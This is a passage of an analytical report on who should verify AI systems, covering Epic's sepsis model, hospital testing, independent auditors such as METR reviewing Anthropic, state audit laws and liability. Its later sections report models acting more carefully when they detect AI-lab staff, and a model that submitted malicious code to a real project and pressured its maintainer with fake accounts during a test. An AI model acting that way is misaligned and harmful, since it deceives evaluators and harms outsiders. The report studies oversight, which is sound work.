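Much of the difference between the two accuracy figures came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases by billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore tested whether the model could predict doctors' recognition of sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's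 and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

The company and the hospital had tested for different intended behavior. A hospital buys an early warning system to learn about patients whom its doctors have not yet noticed, but a system can pass its supplier's test without being tested for that. In a later Michigan study, the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

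Epic replied that the 2021 analysis had ignored the tuning that hospitals must do before they use the model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that the company called Michigan's cutoff low, suitable for a team that wants to flag more patients, and said a higher one would produce fewer false alarms for doctors and nurses. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see the full formula.

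The choice of cutoff does not explain the low AUROC, because AUROC is calculated across all possible cutoffs. A higher cutoff produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and the model still ranks patients in the same order. Hospitals could not easily improve the ranking themselves, because the first version of the model used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital.

Michigan's result still came from one health system, and other systems got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version. The top of that range matches the best figure Epic had reported, so Epic's numbers were probably attainable in some places. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals,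 in which the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses, and more cancer patients. This variation also weakens the manufacturers' argument about locked models, because Epic's formula stayed the same while its accuracy changed with the patients, and a single hospital's patients can change over the years.

This story gives some support to both sides. A deployer's own test found a problem that the developer's figures had not revealed, as the case for local testing would predict. But by the time of this test, which its researchers described as the first independent one, the model had been on sale for about three years and hundreds of hospitals were using it. Other hospitals may have tested it privately without publishing, but any such results did not stop the model from spreading.

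### What Epic and the hospitals did next

Epic released a second version in 2022 that divides the work differently. The company sets the model's design and inputs, and each hospital trains its own copy on data from its own past patients. Hospitals that do this have different models under one product name, so a test of the copy Epic trained can't fully cover them.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version at four US health systems. They collected scores for 227,091 hospital encounters, starting when each site switched the model on. To compare the sites, they found the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

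| Health system | AUROC | Cutoff that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were close to the researchers'. The cutoffs varied much more between sites. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's cutoff of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and nobody could have measured the shortfall without Michigan's data.

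The last column of the table shows an assumption of use. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed nearly a third of sepsis cases. The developer knew about this restriction, but only the hospital could find out how often it applied to its patients.

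The study may have made the model look more accurate than it was. Doctors at the four systems saw the alerts and may have ordered more tests and antibiotics because of them, and the researchers used those orders to identify sepsis. All four systems had also trained the model on their own patients, so the results don't apply to a hospital that doesn't do so.

Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, avoided the first problem by testing before anyone used the tool. It trained its copy on about 250,000 past encounters, then ran it from March to August 2024, storing a score for every adult patient every 15 minutes without showing it to the doctors. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared the scores with the outcomes of 198,494 encounters. Three standard definitions of sepsis gave 5,832,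 3,881 and 2,366 cases among the same patients, with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common first step when doctors suspect sepsis, the AUROC under the first definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

Supporters of deployer verification have this sort of test in mind. It used the hospital's own model and patients, and it came before the decision to launch. But being on site isn't enough, because the hospital still had to choose a definition of sepsis, and that choice made as much difference as moving between some of the hospitals in the four-site study.

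Few hospitals could repeat this exercise without help. Epic has tried to make local testing easier with a free, open-source program called Seismometer. According to Hain, it spares a hospital's data scientists the most time-consuming step, matching the hospital's data to the model's inputs and outcomes. Gamble (2025), in *Epic's Open-Source Tool Designed to Help Evaluate AI Models*, lists Michigan Medicine among the early users, checking its sepsis model. It seems sensible for Epic to supply the method and hospitals the patient data, though this means the company that sells the model also wrote the software used to evaluate it. Outsiders can at least check that software because its code is open.

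Hospitals have been slow to replace the old model. Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations were still using the first. By then, four years had passed since the Michigan study and nearly three since Epic released the better second version. Some of the organizations still using the first version may have checked it on their own patients and been satisfied, which is possible given how widely its results varied, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

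### Which hospitals test their models

Nong and colleagues examined how common local testing is, using answers from more than 2,400 hospitals to a 2023 national survey. Among hospitals with predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reported. The American Hospital Association sends the survey to hospital chief executives each year, and the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology usually answers it.

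*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports newer figures, from 2024. Of 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% after deployment. These figures include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. The shares that tested all or most of their models were 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias, and 58% after deployment.

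Hospitals' testing of their models improved over the year, but by less than the jump from 61% to 82% that the two analyses seem to show together. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals had already evaluated at least some models for accuracy in 2023. Nong's figures are much closer to the shares that tested all or most of their models that year, which were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. On that measure, testing for accuracy rose by eight percentage points and testing for bias by 13.

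For accuracy testing, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know", and for bias testing 21% did. Only about 3% and 5%, respectively, said they did no such testing. If the person who knows most about a hospital's software can't say whether anyone has tested a model, any test results seem unlikely to be guiding its use. The survey also doesn't measure how good the tests were, so a hospital that looked at 50 alerts can presumably give the same answer as Mass General Brigham.

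Testing varies with resources, much as those who favor making the developer verify would expect. In the 2023 data, hospitals with high operating margins, hospitals in larger systems, and those that had built their own models were more likely to test on local data. In 2024, Chang and colleagues again found more testing at larger hospitals, urban and suburban hospitals, and members of hospital systems. Government-owned hospitals and critical access hospitals, a US legal category for small, remote hospitals, tested less.

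Poorer hospitals also use fewer of these tools. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. The survey's figures on testing cover only hospitals that use predictive AI, so they would understate the lack of skill if some hospitals had avoided AI because they couldn't check it. The American Hospital Association says many have avoided it for this reason. A strict duty to verify, placed on every deployer, might therefore keep more small hospitals from using AI at all. That would harm their patients if the tool works in small hospitals and protect them if it works only in large academic ones, which nobody can know without testing it in small hospitals.

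### Whether results carry over, and who can see what

Most people on both sides would accept that it is better to test the finished product on typical patients than to test something else. They disagree about whether a result from one place holds in another, and about which party has access to what a test requires.

If results carry over, the developer's single large test is far more efficient, as the arithmetic on 30,000 letters shows. But that arithmetic assumed that the hospitals were alike. An average failure rate of one in ten thousand across 100 hospitals could mean that every hospital has that rate, or that 99 hospitals have no failures and one hospital, perhaps the one with the scanned medication lists, has a wrong drug in one letter out of a hundred. The developer's pooled test can produce the same total in both cases, while testing 300 letters from the hospital with the failures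 would reveal the problem 95% of the time.

Results from Epic's second model suggest that whether a finding carries over between sites depends on the property measured. The model's ability to rank patients carried over fairly well from Epic's sites to four others, though each had trained its own copy. The right cutoff did not carry over at all. For the discharge letters, a model's general tendency to invent drugs may carry over from one hospital to the next, but its handling of a particular ward's records probably won't. Experiments on adapted models give more direct evidence about this than hospital studies do.

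Rules partly determine what each party can see, and in the United States those rules have just changed. From January 2025, makers of certified records software had to show users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offered, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included the tool's intended patients, known limits, training data and test performance. The hospital association pointed to transparency standards of this kind in its letter of February 2026. In October, the responsible federal office dropped the requirement as part of a wider rule, described in Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The change takes effect around the end of the year. When the office proposed it, one of its reasons was that nobody had shown these "model cards" to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's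 *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. That seems the wrong standard, because the natural readers of such a list are the people who decide whether to buy a tool and how to test it. They will now have to ask for the same facts in their contracts.

An editorial from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente, published with the 2021 Michigan study, called for health systems to employ data scientists who could check models locally. It predicted that more of the burden of verification would shift to developers, because more complex models might make local checks impossibly hard. Developers would then have to publish much more about performance or share data and code.

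This worry seems overstated when it comes to finding faults. Michigan's researchers could measure the model's accuracy from its scores and the patients' outcomes, and a pharmacist can check the drug names in a letter against a record without knowing anything about the language model that wrote the letter. Explaining a fault is harder. Singh's explanation depended on knowing how Epic had defined sepsis when it built the model. Michigan could also change its cutoff or switch the alerts off, but it had to wait for Epic to release a better version.

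## The case for independent auditors

Epic had a product to sell when it reported how accurate its first sepsis model was. A hospital that has paid for a tool, trained its nurses to use it and told its board about it would also rather hear that the tool works. Michigan's researchers published a bad result anyway, but many hospitals have no academic team looking for publishable findings.

If the developer and the deployer both benefit from a favorable result, somebody who doesn't should examine the system, preferably all of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that outsiders examine consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains more rigorously than AI. They want outside experts to verify the safety and security claims made by developers of "frontier" models, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the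 best.

They also argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because some details are legitimately secret and others make sense only to an expert. An auditor can read them in confidence and publish a conclusion. In Groningen, for example, an auditor could have read Epic's confidential instructions and told the hospital whether they covered allergies.

Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that test or certify AI systems, including METR, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. These organizations would get more work if the proposal succeeded. That is a reason to examine the details closely, though the argument about interests doesn't depend on who makes it.

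### Audits of a model, a product or an organization

The term "audit" covers several kinds of review, each of which can address different verification gaps. An auditor of the language model behind the discharge letters would test the model by itself, perhaps for invented facts or harmful answers. An auditor of the finished product would run the vendor's assistant on patients' records and compare the drug names. An auditor of an organization's procedures would ask who approves a release, which tests the company requires and what happens to complaints, possibly without reading any of the letters.

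| Gap | Audit of the model | Audit of the finished product | Audit of an organization's procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tests the combination | Cannot find it | Runs the missing test, if the auditor has real records | Shows that nobody has planned the test |
| The system changes after testing | Covers one version of the model | Covers one version of the product | Shows whether the company retests after changes |
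| A supplier does not pass on an assumption of use | Can identify the condition | Can check whether it holds on a given ward | Shows whether the company tells its customers |
| Each party thinks another has checked | Cannot find it | Finds the untested behavior, but not why nobody tested it | Finds it only by looking at more than one company |
| Nobody has to fix a fault | Cannot find it | May find the fault itself | Shows that nobody has the duty, but cannot create one |

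Only the product audit would catch an invented drug, but its result may no longer hold after the next change to the instructions. Findings about procedures last longer, since a company can keep retesting after it replaces the model. However, a company can have excellent written procedures even if nobody has ever compared its letters with a record.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organization. They warn against "abstraction errors", such as testing one component and drawing conclusions about everything around it. But the organization they have in mind is a frontier developer, and two of the gaps in the table arise mainly between companies. If a developer leaves medical testing to its customers, an auditor who sees only the developer's files might find nothing wrong. The auditor would also have to read the customers' files to discover that they leave the testing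 to the developer.

The closest example so far is a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot shows that competitors will sometimes give the same outside auditor access. But all four companies are developers. An audit of the discharge assistant would have to follow one model through a host and a vendor to a hospital, and each of them would have to agree to it.

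### What supporters ask for

Auditors first need access to evidence. Brundage and colleagues list the model's inner workings, the training process, records of decisions and interviews with staff, with access proportionate to what the audit is meant to establish. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, because auditors mainly need people to talk to.

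Independence is harder to define. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic rules out evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially. Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies test each other's models, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Rivals would be competent, but they would also have a stake in the result, because they can gain from an unfavorable one.

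The skills an auditor needs depend on what is being audited. Chiodo thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role, since a role with no counterpart on the audit team goes unexamined. For the discharge letters, that would mean at least a pharmacist and someone who understands language models. Few organizations employ both, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form groups.

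Auditors must also be free to publish bad news. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public might get a shortened report while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full one.

Finally, readers need to know how much confidence an audit justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let auditors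 rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. For now, even a very good audit depends partly on the company's honesty.

They would also have findings expire, as *R-BED* would, but automatically, once any stated condition no longer holds. For example, an audit of the discharge assistant might hold only while it runs on GPT-4o with a given set of instructions, in wards with typed medication lists.

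### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that grew out of ARC's evaluation work, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In May, METR (2026) criticized the February report's section on AI automating research. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to establish much. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

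Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is a more revealing case. One section covers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, and argues from eight claims that the risk of catastrophe is low. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment.

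In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers, who called their work "relatively lightweight", used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of its evidence and did not investigate the models or the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

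METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But it thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of the company's alignment training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

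METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence for outside audits, since nobody could have reached that view by reading the public document, however carefully. It also shows why the headline of an audit can mislead. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, but their agreement depends on what the models can't do, so it has to be revisited whenever the company trains a stronger one.

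METR was already working more closely with Anthropic by then. Its staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In mid-October, Anthropic announced that six METR evaluators would have access much like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company could not veto their findings.

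Anthropic kept a right to redact, however, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that the redactions had happened, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

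METR saw one report for its October review, which it published in full. It saw far more for its November review, but the published version left out most of its best evidence. The November conclusions probably deserve more weight, though readers have to take more of them on trust. How much readers can trust them depends on the auditor's independence.

### Where outside audits are promised or required

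On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have controls that monitor their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports and ensures that problems get fixed.

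The last layer is a version of Thompson's design responsibility, because the committee's job is to watch how the other checks fit together. But the committee sits inside one company, so it can't oversee a vendor or a hospital, and no law obliges the company to create it. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord originally had no deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor, form the internal team, and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim for the board committee to have met. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

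The accord also doesn't define an auditor. Avani Desai complains in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that it doesn't say who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then give them a good report. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from the stricter rules she recommends. But the omission is real, and two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

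Three states have gone beyond promises, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that gave input on the Illinois bill and testified on the California bills.

| Measure | What it does | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Promises outside audits of safety controls | Six signatories, as developers of frontier models | Voluntary |
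| Illinois SB 315 | Requires an independent audit every year, with rules on access and publication | Frontier developers | Enacted |
| California SB 813 | Has a state agency convene groups to set standards for auditors | Auditors | Enacted |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register and bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits | Auditors | Enacted |
| Virginia HB 797 | Has a state commission study how to license auditors | Nobody yet | Enacted; a licensing bill may follow in 2027 |
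| FRONTIER Act | Would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators | Frontier developers | Proposed in the US House |

Only the Illinois law requires audits, and federal legislation might override parts of it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have preempted a good deal of state AI law.

None of these measures requires an audit of the hospital's discharge assistant. In the Groningen chain, OpenAI signed the accord, but Microsoft, Epic and the hospital did not. A firm that audits a medical product would presumably have to join California's register, but the hospital has no duty to hire such a firm. The new rules largely do not cover the gaps that worry hospitals most, such as an untested combination of model and records.

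A vendor can still buy an audit voluntarily. Desai mentions a new audit from the main American accountants' body and AIUC that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. That is closer to what a hospital needs. But if a vendor rewrites its agents' instructions the day after a test, the change could go untested for three months.

### Paid by the audited, or friends with them

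Companies pay most of the auditors who examine them, and can replace an auditor whose reports they dislike. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the books they approve, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after it had approved Enron's books. The example is also evidence against relying on reputation, because the risk to Andersen's reputation didn't stop it from approving them.

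Brundage and colleagues take the objection seriously and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also call for an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees the firms that audit American public companies. This body could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. An auditor also doesn't have to be paid by the company it audits. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven weeks there, although the company gave it free use of its models for the work.

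Auditors can depend on a company without taking its money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Chiodo expects embedded auditors to join the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticize people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

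This is Thompson's conflict between independence and knowledge, and laws can help with part of it. An audit that Illinois requires every year doesn't depend on Anthropic's goodwill, even if the developer chooses the auditor. Laws can't do much about auditors socializing with the developer's staff, but cooling-off periods and having a second auditor review the file would probably help. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that its staff can still disagree with the companies they evaluate.

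### Tests that lag behind the models

Auditors may also lack adequate methods. In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Given the same tasks, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason longer and more critically, when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' written reasoning no longer reveals when they have recognized someone. An auditor could therefore see better behavior than the public gets and have no sign of the difference.

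Chiodo proposes sampling a model's work when the model has no sign of a test. Steinhardt objects that this finds problems only after they have begun. Both seem right, and how much the objection matters depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. A pharmacist can check the drug names in letters that the discharge assistant has already written for real patients. No auditor was present when the model wrote them, so a good result can't be due to the model recognizing one. An auditor who wants to know whether a model would ever help with a cyberattack can't simply wait for it to happen and count the cases.

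### The auditor as one more hand

An outside tester has to run the system somewhere, and running it can cause harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute has said no harm resulted.

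The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice for such tests at the time. The model also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its generally released models, as is usual when testers want to measure what a model can do. Together, these routine choices let a model with hacking skills reach a stranger's project. The institute has since stopped leaving internet access on by default.

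XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the two parties still disagreed after the follow-up about why newer models behaved better, though both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The improvement might come from better training, or from the newer models more often recognizing that they were being tested.

This was not the only such accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that one outside partner had built. In the partner's setup, the models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic later told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". According to a critic's list that Mowshowitz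 reproduces, Anthropic walked back that statement. Because an outside partner had built the tests, Anthropic could point to someone else's mistake.

The same case also supports outside scrutiny. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth, which an outside tester's error had caused. Assembling transcripts to share with METR, a different outside organization, helped staff uncover that incident in August. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

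Thompson's defense of extra overseers works only if their job has clear limits. For an AI audit, the contract should at least state who controls the internet connection, who watches the test while it runs, and who warns any outsiders affected. It must also state what happens to the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behavior by themselves. She wants a "clear allocation of responsibilities" and a duty for companies to fix the deficiencies that testers find.

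## The case for shared duties and joint liability

Bogen calls for a clear allocation of responsibilities but doesn't say who should allocate them. The companies could agree in writing, before launch, on what each will check and what each may assume without checking. Or the law could make each company liable for the whole of any harm, which would give them a reason to agree on who checks what. Neither approach requires choosing a single best verifier, and the EU is now trying a version of each.

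### A guarantee that depends on a condition

Computer scientists have long had a similar problem with large programs, which are often too complicated to check in one piece. Around 1981, Jayadev Misra, K. Mani Chandy and Cliff Jones worked out early forms of a method now known as assume-guarantee reasoning. An engineer checks one part of the program at a time, under a stated assumption about everything around it. In a supply chain, the argument has three steps:

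1. The supplier shows that its part has a property G, the guarantee, wherever a condition A, the assumption, holds.
2. The buyer shows that A holds in the finished system.
3. It follows that the part has G in the finished system.

At the hospital, G could be the drug rule (a draft names only drugs in the patient's record), and A could be the vendor's assumption of use (every ward keeps complete, typed medication lists). The vendor can do its step without visiting the hospital, and a hospital pharmacist who knows nothing about language models can do the other step by visiting the wards.

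Suppose the ward with the scanned lists switched to them only in May, after the pharmacist's visit. The assistant hasn't changed, and the vendor's test result is still true. But A is false on that ward, so the conclusion no longer follows there and the guarantee is void. The assistant may still cope well with the scans, but nobody has evidence that it does. The hospital can restore A by typing the lists, stop using the assistant on that ward, or ask the vendor to test on scanned lists and offer a guarantee with a weaker condition.

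The vendor is also a buyer, and it assumes a particular version of the language model. When the host replaces GPT-4o, the vendor's step fails, no matter how carefully the pharmacist has inspected the wards.

A guarantee about a language model can only be a failure rate, but the same reasoning works with numbers. Suppose A fails for a share *a* of letters, and the assistant breaks the drug rule in a share *g* of the letters for which A holds. Its performance on the rest is unknown, so the overall failure rate could be as high as *a* + (1 − *a*)*g*. A test of 300 letters with no failures puts *g* below about 1%. If 8% of patients come from the ward with scanned lists, the overall rate could still be as high as 8.9%. In a week with Groningen's 1,065 discharges, that would mean up to about ten letters from the ordinary wards and all 85 from the ward with scanned lists. Testing another 30,000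 letters with typed lists would reduce the ten to almost nothing but leave the 85 unchanged, so the hospital would do better to spend its effort on the ward with scanned lists.

A also mustn't depend on G. Suppose staff fill in a returning patient's medication list from the last discharge letter. If that letter included an invented drug, the drug is now in the record, and the next letter can repeat it without breaking the rule. Computer scientists accept some circular arguments, in which each step relies only on earlier ones, but these need a correct starting point and a guarantee that never fails, so one that holds 99% of the time isn't enough.

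### How car makers write the conditions down

Car makers buy many of their electronic parts from suppliers, so they routinely have to divide safety work between companies. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls for a "development interface agreement" when a car maker and a supplier share the development of a safety-related system. The agreement names a safety manager on each side and lists which company does each task and which documents they will exchange.

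Some parts are not designed for a particular car. A chip maker may design a processor for brakes and sell it to a dozen manufacturers years later. The standard calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Its supplier records its assumptions about the future vehicle, for example that another component will cut the power within a few milliseconds if the chip signals a fault. The car maker must then confirm that each assumption holds for its own vehicle. If one is false, somebody has to change the car or the part and work out what else the change affects.

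A general-purpose language model is also a part built for no particular product, so the rule seems natural to borrow, but it would be harder to apply. A brake chip has a limited set of inputs, and its maker can list most of the conditions that matter, whereas a language model accepts any text, and its developer may not know which features of a medical record its test results depend on. The car maker also assembles the vehicle, approves it and can recall it, and no company in the hospital's chain can do all three.

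Contracts also have limits. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that a buyer can obtain information by contract only if it can specify what it wants and the supplier can understand the request. According to the paper, suppliers of AI agents, which act on their own, are also likely to resist making promises about performance because they can't predict what an agent will do.

A regulator can strengthen the buyer's position. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires the firms it regulates to make sure their outsourced IT suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and allow access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers. A health regulator could presumably do the same for hospitals by requiring them to obtain notice of every change to an AI product. Vendors would then have to agree to give notice or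 lose their hospital customers.

### How a changed condition got lost on the 737 MAX

Aviation has divided safety work between companies and regulators for decades, with far more paperwork than any AI supply chain. Even so, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. DW reported that investigators suspected MCAS had acted on readings from a single faulty sensor, which wrongly indicated that the plane was about to stall.

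Boeing originally designed MCAS for extreme maneuvers. Early in development, it told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the system would not activate often, so the FAA did not review it in detail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). That decision depended on MCAS activating rarely, but Boeing changed the design during flight tests in 2016. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* explains that MCAS would now also operate at lower speeds in normal flight. Boeing also made the system stronger, so each activation could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6.

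The safety assessment the FAA had still described the weaker system. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing "did not submit certification documents to FAA detailing the change" (The National, *Boeing concealed key 737 Max design changes from US regulator*). The assessment also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted MCAS activation without simulating the sensor fault that could cause it. In a real failure, that fault would set off several other alarms at the same time.

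Some people at the FAA knew about the change, including test pilots who had flown the new version in the summer of 2016. But the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the staff who approved the required level of pilot training did not know. Both groups made decisions that relied on the old description.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, and that limitations in the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of an international panel, was harsher on the FAA. The panel thought the agency had failed to apply some of its own rules and lacked the staff and expertise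 to oversee the new system. Reuters reported that the panel also found that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents Boeing submitted.

An explicit division of work therefore didn't prevent the gap, and one of its terms probably helped to create it. The FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify which of its own changes from earlier aircraft were significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it.

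A vendor that reports only "major" updates to its discharge assistant would have the same discretion. It would be safer to require the vendor to report every change to the model or the instructions directly to the pharmacist who runs the tests, not just to "the hospital". The pharmacist might then receive a notice every week, which is tolerable only if rerunning the test takes little work, as it could with 300 stored records and a program that compares drug names.

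### Making each company liable for the whole harm

Agreements like these depend on every party keeping to them even when breaking them would be cheaper. Joint and several liability, an old legal rule, makes each party care whether the others have done their part.

Suppose a court awards €300,000 to the patient who bled and holds the developer, the vendor and the hospital equally at fault. If each owes only its own share and the vendor is bankrupt, the patient gets €200,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can demand the full €300,000 from any one of them. If the developer pays, it can claim €100,000 back from the hospital. Depending on national law, the developer then either bears the bankrupt vendor's share alone or splits it with the hospital. The patient no longer carries the risk that one of the three can't pay.

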